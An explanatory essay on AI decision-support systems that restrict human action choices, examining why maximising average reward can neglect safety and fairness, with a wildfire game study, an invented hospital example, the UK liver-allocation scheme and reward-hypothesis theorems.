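# Safety and fairness in high-stakes decision support: alternatives to maximising average reward

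## Human-AI decision support and the average reward it maximises

AI decision support means using an AI model to help a person choose, while the person still makes some or all of the final decisions. Straitouri (2026), in *Designing Systems to Improve Humans, Reliably*, names medicine, drug discovery, criminal justice and education as fields where interest in it is growing. Some decisions stand alone, as when a radiologist labels a single scan. Others come in a series where each choice changes the situation for the next, as when a doctor adjusts a drug dose every few hours or a fire commander repeatedly decides where to send water.

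Designers usually tune a decision support system to maximise the average total reward that the person and the system collect together over a series of decisions.

### States, rewards and the average

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback on its actions. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as which parts of a forest are burning and how densely trees cover the rest. An *action* is one of the options available in that state. After each action, the state changes, partly by chance, and the decision-maker receives a *reward*, a number that the task's designer assigns to the result. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take, or which choices to offer, in each state. Decision support involves both a policy written by the system's designers and the human's own policy, which nobody fully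 knows.

A series of decisions produces a series of rewards, and designers usually add these up with a discount. They pick a discount factor γ slightly below 1 and multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ to the power t. Later rewards then count for less, and the sum stays finite even if the series never ends. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The average cumulative reward is the expected value of the discounted sum:

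$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right]$$

"Expected" here means averaged over everything that can vary between cases: the starting state, chance events in the environment, the person's inconsistency, and any randomness built into the system.

Reinforcement learning has another objective with a similar name, the "average-reward criterion", which measures the long-run reward per step, without discounting. It averages over time instead of over cases, so it can rank policies differently from average cumulative reward. Suppose one policy loses 50 points in its first ten steps and then earns 1 point per step forever, while a rival earns 1 point per step from the start. The average-reward criterion scores them as equal, because an early loss doesn't change the average over an infinite run. Average cumulative reward favours the rival. For a task that ends, such as fighting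 a single fire, the long-run reward per step is zero whatever the commander does, so the average-reward criterion gives good and bad commanders the same score.

### Three designs, and the hope of complementarity

Designers of decision support usually aim for *complementarity*, meaning that the human with the system does better on average than either the human or the AI alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the standard formal version for prediction tasks, in which the team's measured loss must be strictly lower than both the human's loss and the AI's. With a good AI model, the team can easily beat the unaided human, but beating the model is harder because the human has to contribute something. The human is usually expected to contribute knowledge the model lacks, such as what a doctor learns from talking with the patient or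 a sports scout learns from watching the player.

Human-AI teams frequently do worse than individuals, especially on decision-making tasks, according to the review of earlier work in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026). The risk of this depends a good deal on how the system divides the work.

Some systems give **advice**, which the person may ignore. For example, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2026) presents an algorithm that infers simple tips for running a virtual kitchen, and tests it on online workers in large randomised experiments. The effect of advice is hard to predict because the person stays in full control.

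Dieckow and Murena show how correct advice can leave a user worse off. In their example, a user first goes left or right. Left earns 0.5 points and ends the task. Right leads to a second choice, where left loses 1 point and right earns 1. The best plan is to go right twice, for a total of 1. An inexperienced user goes left at once, and would pick at random if she reached the second choice. Now suppose an assistant recommends the best plan, and she follows each recommendation with probability α and otherwise acts as she would have alone. She earns 0.5 if she ignores the first recommendation, 1 if she follows both, and 0 on average if she follows only the first. Her expected total is therefore (1 − α)/2 + α², which beats 0.5 only if α is above one half. At α = 0.25 it is about 0.44, so she would have done better without help. Dieckow and Murena propose that the assistant estimate the user's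 actual habits as it goes along and plan around them. So far they have tested this on simulated users in a toy environment.

In deferral, the system decides some cases itself and leaves the rest to a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having participants assign patients to appointment slots in a fictional hospital. For each batch of 20 patients, an algorithm made the assignments it was most confident in and left the remaining patients to the participant. The researchers gave participants more accurate information than the algorithm had, to imitate a scheduler who knows the patients. Across 800 participants and 6,400 tasks, the average result was best when the algorithm assigned 2 patients and the human assigned 18. When participants had to assign all 20 in two minutes, they did a little worse, perhaps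 because the load was too much for them.

With **restricted sets**, the system removes some options and the person must choose from the rest. This design began with one-off classification, where the person picks a label, such as a diagnosis, from a *prediction set*. *Designing Decision Support Systems using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) builds such sets with conformal prediction. In the basic form of this method, the designer takes a classifier and a batch of past cases with known labels, and finds the threshold (λ) at which the sets would have contained the correct label in, say, 90% of those cases. If new cases resemble the old ones, their sets will contain the correct label about as often, and this frequency is called *coverage*.

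A prediction set that lists every possible label has 100% coverage but doesn't help anyone choose, so high coverage alone doesn't make a set useful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati et al., 2024) proves that conformal sets do not in general maximise people's average accuracy. Restricting experts to the set still seems to help. In a large study summarised in *Improving decision making with machine learning provably* (Gomez Rodriguez), experts who had to choose from the prediction set did better than experts who could always overrule it.

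Sets are attractive because the person never has to judge when to trust the AI, which people find hard. The drawback is that the system removes options that the person cannot restore.

### How the action-set system works

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, extended the idea from single labels to series of actions. At each step, their system offers an *action set*, a subset of the possible actions from which the human must choose. Reinforcement learning programs often use a similar filter, known as action masking, to rule out invalid or unsafe moves, but this system's filter is meant to improve a person's performance rather than the program's own.

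Each step runs as follows.

1. An AI agent scores every available action. The score might be the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it took that action and played well afterwards.
2. The system rescales the scores so that they lie between 0 and 1.
3. The best action goes into the set automatically. Any other action joins it if its scaled score, plus a small random boost W, comes within ε of the best score.
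4. The human looks at the situation, possibly seeing more of it than the AI does, and picks an action from the set.

In symbols, with a₍₁₎ for the top-ranked action and q̃ for the scaled score, action a enters the set when

$$\tilde q(s,a) + W \;\ge\; \tilde q(s,a_{(1)}) - \varepsilon .$$

The threshold ε controls how much agency the human has. For example, four actions could have scaled scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.00, ignoring the boost for now.

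| ε | Lowest score that qualifies | Actions in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 4 |

At ε = 0 the human has no choice at all, and at ε = 1 the human chooses freely.

Two features of this construction matter for high-stakes use. First, it has no counterpart to coverage, so the set always includes the action the AI scores highest but is not guaranteed to include the best action. Second, on the natural reading that scores are scaled across the actions available in each state, the scaling discards the absolute size of the stakes. Raw scores of −1, −1.05, −1.2 and −2 produce the same four scaled scores above as raw scores of −10, −10.5, −12 and −20. The human gets the same amount of freedom in both situations, although a poor choice lowers the raw score ten times as much in the second.

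The designers then choose ε to maximise the average cumulative reward:

$$\varepsilon^* = \underset{\varepsilon \in [0,1]}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right]$$

This formula is the whole objective. It yields a single ε for every state and every user, and it depends only on the reward.

### Why the average changes smoothly with ε

ε* depends on how people behave when they face a restricted set, so the designers can't calculate it and have to try out values on real people. They can test only a limited number of values, and the random boost makes the trials more informative.

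Without the boost, the third action in the example would be absent at every ε below 0.20 and present at every ε from 0.20 upwards. Average reward could jump at that point, and testing at 0.19 would give no information about 0.20. With the boost, the action becomes gradually more likely to appear as ε approaches 0.20. Straitouri and colleagues draw W from a half-normal distribution (a bell curve folded at zero, so W is never negative) with a spread parameter σ of 0.01. The third action then appears about 0.3% of the time at ε = 0.17, 32% at 0.19, 62% at 0.195, and always from 0.20.

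Their Proposition 1 turns this into a general bound. Since the system adds actions strictly in order of rank, only m different sets can arise from m actions. Move the threshold from ε to ε′, add up the changes in the probabilities of those m sets, and the total is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}\;|\varepsilon - \varepsilon'| .$$

For σ = 0.01, the multiplier is about 160, so a shift of 0.001 in ε changes the probabilities by at most 0.16 in total. The bound does not depend on the number of actions.

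Proposition 2 carries the result over to reward. Write L_c for the multiplier just given and r_max for the largest reward, positive or negative, that one step can bring. A small change in ε slightly changes which sets the human sees, and so which actions the human takes. That alters the immediate reward by at most r_max · L_c · |ε − ε′|. It also sends some cases down a different path, and no path can be worth more than r_max/(1 − γ) in total. Summing these effects over all later steps, with discounting, brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The average cumulative reward therefore changes by at most

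$$\frac{L_c\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;|\varepsilon - \varepsilon'| .$$

A function whose rate of change is limited in this way is called Lipschitz continuous. The proof assumes that the reward is bounded and that people's responses to a given situation and set do not change over time. A cost can also be bounded. Someone who loses patience with the restrictions over many sessions would fit the second assumption poorly, unless the state includes their history.

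The bound is also very loose. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, it allows the average to change by about 1.6 million times r_max per unit of ε, even though the totals can never differ by more than 200 times r_max. It rules out sudden jumps in the average but gives a designer little idea of how quickly the average changes. In their experiments, the team simply set the speed limit L to 150.

### The search for the best ε

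Straitouri and colleagues treat the choice of ε as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces many slot machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one by playing. Here each value of ε is a machine, and one play is a complete series of decisions by a person at that setting.

The search splits the range from 0 to 1 in half, tests the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75, over several plays each, and averages the totals. It discards any interval whose average is below the best by more than (2 + L/2) times the interval's length, so the allowed gap narrows as the intervals shrink. It then halves the remaining intervals and repeats the process with more plays per midpoint. Smoothness justifies discarding a whole interval after testing one point, because if the midpoint is far enough below the best, the other points in the interval cannot match the best either.

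Under Proposition 3, the gap between the chosen setting and the best one shrinks roughly as n to the power −1/(d + β), where n is the budget of plays, d reflects how widely the near-best settings spread out, and β controls how fast the number of plays grows from round to round. The proposition holds only with a certain probability, and at β = 2, which the team used, the proof's bound on the chance of failure exceeds 1, so support for that value has to come from the experiment. On data from the team's human study, the search got closer to the best ε than a baseline that spread its plays evenly over 100 values.

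One reported run used 30,000 plays, nearly twice as many as people had completed, so it must have used some recorded games more than once. A live search can't reuse recorded games, so every play needs a person making real decisions, some of them at settings that turn out to be bad.

### The wildfire study

The human study was an online game. The player sees a 10 by 10 grid of forest tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. At every step, each burning tile may ignite its healthy neighbours, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that depends on how many trees the neighbour has. The player extinguishes one burning tile with water; a tile without water burns out after three steps. The reward at each step is minus the number of tiles that have just caught fire. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the player's score is the number of healthy tiles left. The system intervenes by fading out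 some of the burning tiles, which the player then cannot select.

Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 participants to play 10 games each, for a total of 16,000 games, 400 for each value of ε. They doubled the pay of the top 10% of scorers to encourage effort. The AI agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate the future reward of each action. The researchers trained it on 150,000 simulated games, which it played alone.

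The best results came at ε of around 0.1 (the reported range is 0.08 to 0.12). At the best setting, players with the system achieved an average cumulative reward 29.65% higher than players who chose freely and 2.31% higher than the AI agent playing by itself. The p-value for these differences was 0.01. The distribution of results with the system also dominated the other two, meaning that for any given total, the share of games that reached it was at least as large with the system as when players chose freely or the AI agent played alone.

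Rewards in this game are negative, so the natural reading is that players with the system lost about 30% less forest, after discounting, than players on their own. On that reading, the AI agent alone would have cut the losses by about 28%, so nearly all of the gain over unaided players comes from the AI. The human's choice within the set adds a little more, which is what makes this complementarity, and it is interesting that weaker players could improve a stronger agent at all. But the 2.31% gain over the agent alone is small, and the team seems to have picked the best range of ε from the same games in which it measured the gain, which tends to overstate it.

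The test may also have understated how much people can add, because the AI agent saw the same game state as the players. The players therefore had none of the private knowledge that a doctor or a scout brings. The researchers call the task a toy and ask for studies of real decisions, though they note that this study cost £5,280.

### Why the best ε cannot do worse on average than either extreme

Straitouri and colleagues state that, by design, a human using their system does at least as well on average as the human or the AI alone. At ε = 1 the set contains every action, so the human is in effect unaided. At ε = 0, with a small σ, it contains only the AI's top choice, so the AI in effect decides alone. The designer chooses the setting with the highest average reward from a range that includes both of these, so the chosen setting cannot do worse on average than either. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and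 colleagues make the same argument for deferral, where b = 0 leaves every decision to the algorithm and b = 20 leaves them all to the human.

Advice has no such guarantee, as the left-or-right example shows. Dieckow and Murena can restore a guarantee, but only for an assistant that knows how the user behaves.

The guarantee for sets has three limits. First, it allows for performance that is only equal, which is not complementarity, so experiments must determine whether the best ε lies strictly between the extremes. Second, it applies to the true ε*, but a search with a limited budget returns an approximation. Third, it concerns an average over everyone who uses the system. In the hospital scheduling study, the most skilled 40% of participants got their best results when they handled all 20 patients themselves. If a hospital fixed b at 18 for all its staff because 18 was best overall, those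 people would do worse than they would unaided.

Straitouri and colleagues describe their work as maximising average cumulative reward, and write that for high-stakes domains it would be important to extend the method "to account for safety and fairness considerations". An average can rise while some cases, or some groups of people, do much worse, and the formula for ε* would not reflect this.

Nobody appears to have published that extension as of October 2026. The peer-reviewed version of *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2026), from the AISTATS conference in May, reports the same main results. In her March 2026 talk, Straitouri said the next challenges would come from AI models that generate natural language. Her 2024 paper on controlling counterfactual harm, meaning cases that turn out worse with the system than without it, deals with one-off prediction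 sets. The nearest recent work by others is *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026), which gives risk-averse decision-makers a separate safety guarantee for each action they might take. It also builds on prediction sets, and it leaves measures of the worst outcomes for later research.

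## Why a high average is not enough in high-stakes decisions

Averaging lets one person's gain cancel another person's loss. This is often an acceptable way to judge a system, but it works badly when some of the losses are deaths and when the people who lose are not the people who gain.

### An invented example with 100 patients

A hypothetical hospital has 100 patients. A doctor makes a series of decisions for each patient, and the hospital scores the final result from 0 (death) to 10 (the best possible outcome). Eighty patients belong to group A and 20 to group B, which could be age groups or ethnic groups. Each group contains two blocks of patients, and the two blocks fare differently under the system.

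The hospital can leave its doctors unaided or give them action sets. It is considering three values of ε, which produce narrow, medium and wide sets. All the scores are invented.

| Block | Patients | Unaided | Narrow sets | Medium sets | Wide sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 70 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| A2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| B1 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| B2 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

These scores could arise if the AI agent had learned mostly from patients like those in A1. It would then give too low a rank to the treatment B2 patients need, so narrow sets would leave that treatment out and the doctor could not choose it. Medium sets would include it and still remove some worse options, so B2 patients would do better than with an unaided doctor. Wide sets would remove so few options that they would help only A1.

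| Measure | Unaided | Narrow sets | Medium sets | Wide sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5.8 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Deaths | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Share worse off than unaided | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Group A mean | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.625 | 6.875 |
| Group B mean | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Gap between the groups | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.125 | 1.875 |

A hospital that maximises the average will choose narrow sets, even though ten patients die as a result. Compared with medium sets, narrow sets give each of the 70 patients in A1 one more point, a total gain of 70, and each of the ten patients in B2 six fewer points, a total loss of 60. The net gain of 10 points across 100 patients raises the average by 0.1.

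No single replacement is best in all the other rows. Medium sets are best for the worst tenth and for group B, but they leave the A2 patients slightly worse off than an unaided doctor would. Of the three settings, only wide sets make nobody worse off. The gap between the groups is smallest with no system, but both groups then do worse than with medium sets.

Whether narrow or medium sets have the higher average depends on the score the designers gave death, perhaps without much thought. There is still a serious argument for using the average. Someone who did not know which of the 100 patients she would be has an equal chance of being each one, so it seems she should want the highest expected score. With narrow sets, that means accepting a 10% risk of death in return for a 70% chance of one extra point. If she would refuse, a score of 0 understates how bad death is for her. Scoring death at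 −2 would lower the mean for narrow sets to 7.3, below the mean for medium sets.

Part of the conflict also comes from using one ε for everybody. Straitouri and colleagues note that a different ε for each state might perform better. If the hospital could use the best ε for each block, the mean would rise to 8.2, with no deaths and nobody worse off. But the system would then have to identify B2 patients as the ones it misjudges, and an agent that could do this would probably not misjudge them in the first place.

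### What the average discards

The formula for average cumulative reward has no separate term for irreversible events such as a patient's death. When a patient dies, the rewards stop. If the hospital awards points for each day of good health, the lost days count against the decision that caused the death. If it deducts points for each day in intensive care, death ends the deductions and raises the total, unless the designers add a penalty for death.

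Discounting can also hide harm that comes late. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a decision every six hours, harm that appears four months after a decision gets less than 1% of the weight of the same harm occurring immediately.

Average reward doesn't depend on who bears the bad outcomes. If patients in group A and group B swapped results, the average would stay the same. Changing the score for death doesn't help, because the formula doesn't include group membership.

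Losses also tend to cluster in particular groups, and *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in lending. A bank learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan. It therefore has little data on groups it used to turn away, so its predictions about them are less certain and a cautious rule keeps refusing them. The resulting errors harm those applicants but barely affect the average if the group is small.

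Action sets could produce the same loop. As long as narrow sets exclude the treatment that B2 patients need, the hospital collects no evidence that the treatment works for them. Lee and colleagues find in simulations that a lender can narrow the disparities without losing money overall by deliberately lending to some applicants it is unsure about. Because they used simulated data, they could check what would have happened to rejected applicants, which a real bank can't do.

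A high average reward does not show whether the system made a given person worse off. If ten patients die, the average falls by the same amount whether they would have died anyway or would have lived with an unaided doctor, but the system harmed them only in the second case.

Comparing the full distributions of results can also miss harm to individual patients. Suppose one patient would score 4 without the system and 9 with it, while another would score 8 without it and 5 with it. The lower score rises from 4 to 5 and the higher score from 8 to 9, so the distribution is better throughout with the system, even though the second patient loses three points.

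People can also be harmed while designers search for the best setting. Lee and colleagues warn that a system that learns by trial and error may treat some individuals badly, possibly unlawfully, while it learns a better policy for the group. The search for ε carries the same risk, and a bad setting could harm a patient in a hospital trial much more than a player in an online game, who would only lose points.

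### When the average is good enough

An average is a reasonable objective for the many tasks in which each decision has small stakes, people can make up their losses, and gains and losses fall on roughly the same people. In delivery routing, for example, a bad suggestion delays a driver by a few minutes, and better suggestions the next day make up for it.

When a system makes many decisions for the same person, the average can describe her own experience quite well. Suppose each decision gains her 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the results are independent and follow a bell curve. After one decision, she has a 46% chance of being behind. After 1,000, her expected gain is 100 points, with a standard deviation of about 32, and her chance of being behind is less than 0.1%.

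Repeating a decision that risks an irreversible loss makes that loss more likely. If each decision carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the chance of surviving 1,000 of them is 37%. And if gains and losses fall on different people, repetition benefits only those who gain.

Maximising the average score is fairly harmless in the wildfire game. Burnt tiles never recover, but each one takes away only one of the player's 100 points. Nobody lives in the fictional forest, so the losses do not fall on other people. The higher average also did not come with a worse set of bad games.

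The game therefore can't show whether action sets would protect most of a region by sacrificing one village. The researchers could have tested this by having different families own different tiles and checking whose fires the system kept fading out.

### A real case: liver transplants in the UK

In March 2018 the UK began to offer many donated livers according to an algorithm. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, wrote in *National Liver Offering Scheme* that it expected the algorithm to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

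For each liver, the algorithm gives patients on the national list a Transplant Benefit Score. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 criteria about the recipient and seven about the donor. The British Liver Trust, a charity, says it compares a patient's predicted survival over five years with and without the transplant. The patient with the largest difference gets the offer, and the patient's doctors decide whether the liver is suitable. The algorithm's objective has the same form because it adds up benefit across everyone, although it uses a statistical score rather than an AI agent and picks one patient where an action set would leave several options.

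The scheme looked good by that measure. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how its developers built survival models from registry data and simulated different allocation rules on patients whose data had not been used to build the models. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most life-years in simulation.

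Results in practice were more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025). Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

Younger patients lost out. In a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations accept that fewer people now die waiting. But they object that the five-year limit understates the benefit to younger patients, and they cite modelling in which many younger patients with severe disease scored lower than older patients who were not ill enough to meet the usual criteria for the list.

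That modelling used records of patients assessed in Edinburgh. Patients aged 25 to 49 and those aged 60 or over had equally severe disease, but the older group's median score was nearly twice as high (1,317 against 706). The algorithm predicted similar survival after a transplant for both groups, but without a transplant it predicted survival of 861 days for the younger group and 263 days for the older group.

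The five-year limit also favours the older patient. Five years is 1,826 days, so the younger patient, predicted to live 861 days without a transplant, can gain at most 965 days, while the older one, predicted to live 263 days, can gain up to 1,563. If the younger patient would really live for 30 years after the operation and the older one for 12, the true gains would be about 28 and 11 years, and ranking by these gains would put the younger patient first. According to PSC Support and its co-signatories, the scheme's designers used five years because they lacked longer-term data at the time.

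This part of the problem comes from averaging the wrong quantity, and a longer horizon could reduce it. But the score would still leave out how patients live while they wait. One patient in the joint statement waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Another, who received a transplant at 27, had privately planned suicide in case life got any worse. These accounts show how bad a long wait can be, but not how common such experiences are.

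The scheme's defenders can fairly point out that, according to the same modelling study, death rates evened out across age groups after the scheme began, so the older patients who moved up the queue had a real need. The evidence shows that some younger patients had long and sometimes terrible waits, but not that more of them died.

Two parts of the system did not follow the benefit score. The scheme set aside about 10% of the livers that reached its main stage (491 of 4,910) for patients with less common conditions, whom it ranks mainly by time on the list. Doctors at transplant centres also kept control over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. PSC Support is a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis. Its *NLOS*, a separate response from September 2025, calls the doctors' control a lifeline for some of these patients, because doctors could use their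 discretion to make up for the disadvantage.

Correction has been slow. PSC Support was responding to a draft of the official review, which, according to the charity, links these patients' longer waits to the weight the score gives to age. The draft recommends that the scheme stop using age without adjustment, take quality of life into account and let patients appeal. PSC Support adds that changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that work on implementation would follow.

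## The case for putting safety and fairness into the reward

If maximising the average means accepting ten deaths so that 70 other patients each gain one point, the simplest fix is to change the points. A designer can subtract a penalty for each death, or give some people's points more weight, and then maximise the average as before. This approach is easy to build, and two well-known theorems support it.

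### Two theorems in favour of the average

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the first theorem in the 1940s. It concerns choices between gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain its four premises:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
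- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four premises chooses as if she gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and maximised the expected value of that number. She needs no extra term for caution, because the utilities already include it.

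Continuity also gives a way to find the numbers. With death set at 0 and the best outcome at 10, an analyst can ask a patient the largest risk of death she would accept to move from her present health to the best outcome. If her answer is 1%, her present health is worth 9.9. Hospital staff might casually rate the same health at 8, but a utility of 8 means she would accept a 20% risk of death. Few people would accept that much risk, so a defender of maximising the average can argue that the invented hospital's scores are at fault.

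The economist John Harsanyi extended the result to groups in 1955. His theorem, as Skalse and Abate (2024) describe it in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, assumes that each person's preferences and the group's preferences follow utility functions. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two gambles if they give every person the same expected utility. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. With equal weights and a fixed number of people, maximising that sum is the same as maximising the average.

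The theorem does not determine the weights. Equal weights require a further premise that everyone counts alike, and a way to compare one person's utility with another's. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged a different premise, independence for the group. Suppose two patients have an equal need for one liver. The sum is the same whether the hospital gives the liver to the first patient outright or tosses a coin, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. Anyone who agrees has rejected independence for the group. A defender of the theorem can reply that a fair chance has value for the patients and belongs in their utilities. That saves the theorem, but the hospital must then score how it reached a decision as well as how each patient fared.

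### Putting a price on death

In the 100-patient example, narrow sets score 750 points and medium sets 740, but narrow sets cause ten deaths. With a penalty of p points per death, the total for narrow sets falls to 750 − 10p, so medium sets score higher once p exceeds 1.

| Penalty per death | Mean, narrow sets | Mean, medium sets | Hospital's choice | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.50 | 7.40 | Narrow | 10 |
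| 0.9 | 7.41 | 7.40 | Narrow | 10 |
| 1.1 | 7.39 | 7.40 | Medium | 0 |
| 5 | 7.00 | 7.40 | Medium | 0 |

A fairness weight works the same way. Group A gains 70 points from narrow sets and group B loses 60, so medium sets score higher if the hospital multiplies group B's points by more than 70/60, or about 1.17.

Using a single number also makes the trade-off explicit. A hospital that picks narrow sets gives a death a weight of less than 1 extra point, even if nobody has written that weight down. Once it is written down, patients and regulators can dispute it and spot inconsistencies. If one ward gives up 50 points to prevent a death while another refuses to give up 5, the hospital could prevent more deaths for the same total loss of points.

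Putting safety and fairness into the reward also has an engineering advantage, because standard rewards work with many existing planning and learning algorithms (*The syntax and semantics of goals*, 2026). A designer who adds a penalty can keep the same search for ε, although a large penalty makes the search harder because it loosens the bound on how fast the average can change.

Choosing the weight is the harder problem. Moving the penalty from 1.1 to 0.9 makes the hospital switch from medium to narrow sets, and ten more patients die. Defenders can reasonably reply that if the true penalty is 1.1, narrow sets are worse than medium sets by only one point across all 100 patients, so the mistake is tiny by the hospital's own standard. But this is reassuring only if the true penalty is known to be close to 1. If it is 50, a hospital that uses 0.9 loses 490 points.

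Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the extensive evidence that human behaviour departs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model, but reply that a person's goals are distinct from her behaviour in pursuing them. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less help to a hospital, which can only estimate the true penalty from what people say and do.

The penalty needed to prevent deaths also varies between hospitals. Suppose that in a second hospital narrow sets killed only one patient in B2, and the other nine did as well as with medium sets. Narrow sets would then be 64 points ahead before any penalty, so a penalty of 10 would prevent all ten deaths in the first hospital but allow the one death in the second. Someone who trusts the utilities will accept this, but someone who wants deaths below a certain rate will prefer to fix that rate and adjust the penalty to meet it.

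### Aims that one reward cannot express

A designer who knew exactly what she wanted might still be unable to write it as a reward. Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on history. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that any goal can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues prove that this holds for a Markov reward only if preferences meet a fifth premise as well as the original four. The fifth premise is that adding the same first step to two possible futures shrinks the difference in their value by a fixed factor, the discount for that step.

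Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found tasks that no Markov reward captures. One of their examples adapts easily to fairness. Suppose two drugs are equally acceptable, but a hospital insists on using the same drug for group A and group B. Write V(1,2) for the average reward when group A gets drug 1 and group B gets drug 2. Since the reward scores each patient separately,

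$$V(1,1) + V(2,2) = V(1,2) + V(2,1).$$

If both equal-treatment policies earn the maximum, the two unequal ones must too. A reward therefore cannot single out equal treatment unless the state also records which drug the other group received.

When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, some of the sets had no matching reward in nearly all the conditions they tried. They also provide an efficient algorithm that builds a suitable reward when one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.

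A designer can always express a single fixed policy as a reward by giving +1 for each action that follows the policy and −1 for any other, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains. But a designer who already knows the ideal policy has little need for a reward.

Skalse and Abate use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the aim does. They use it because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. They prove that one Markov reward can combine several aims only as a weighted sum. A penalty per death and extra weight for group B both pass this test. The following aims fail it, apart from special cases such as a limit that every policy already meets.

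| Aim | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| A fixed limit | The highest mean score with at most five expected deaths per 100 patients |
| A ceiling on the group gap | The highest mean score with group B at most one point behind group A |
| Strict priority | The fewest deaths, with the mean score used only to break ties |
| The worse-off group first | The highest possible value for the lower of the two group averages |
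| Standards met | As many ward targets met as possible |
| Caution about totals | A certain total of 5 preferred to an even chance of 11 or 0 |
| Keeping options open | No treatment that makes a return to the patient's starting condition impossible |

The last two fail for different reasons. Caution about totals requires a curve in which each extra point counts for less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that if two Markov rewards rank every possible sequence of events in the same order, one total is a rescaled version of the other, so no Markov reward can produce this curve. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications use. Keeping options open depends on what *could* happen next. A designer can write a reward for this in a single, fully understood environment by listing the states that allow a return, but the same reward will not work in every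 environment.

Under a fixed limit, the best policy can also be a random one. Suppose the hospital allows five expected deaths. Narrow sets break the limit, so it prefers medium sets. But if it tosses a coin for each patient, using narrow sets on heads and medium sets on tails, it expects five deaths and a mean of 7.45, which is higher than with medium sets alone. No penalty makes the coin toss the only best choice, because narrow sets score highest when the penalty is below 1 point, medium sets score highest when it is above 1, and every mixture ties at exactly 1. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the general point that a single reward always has a best policy without randomness, while a constrained goal may not.

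Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate independence, and the coin toss is an example. The hospital prefers medium sets to narrow ones, but reverses that preference when each is mixed half and half with medium sets. A defender of the average will conclude that the hospital's goal is irrational. Few hospital boards would defend the coin toss either, which suggests that many people who want a limit want it as protection in case the scores are wrong, not because they have unusual preferences about gambles. The theorems assume that the scores are right.

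Some of the other failures can be fixed. For example, a decision-maker might first receive 0 or 1 by chance, then choose 0 or 1, and strongly dislike variation in the total. She should choose the opposite of what chance gave her, but she can't if she has forgotten it. Bowling and colleagues point out that adding the earlier reward to the state solves this. However, a larger state means there is more to learn.

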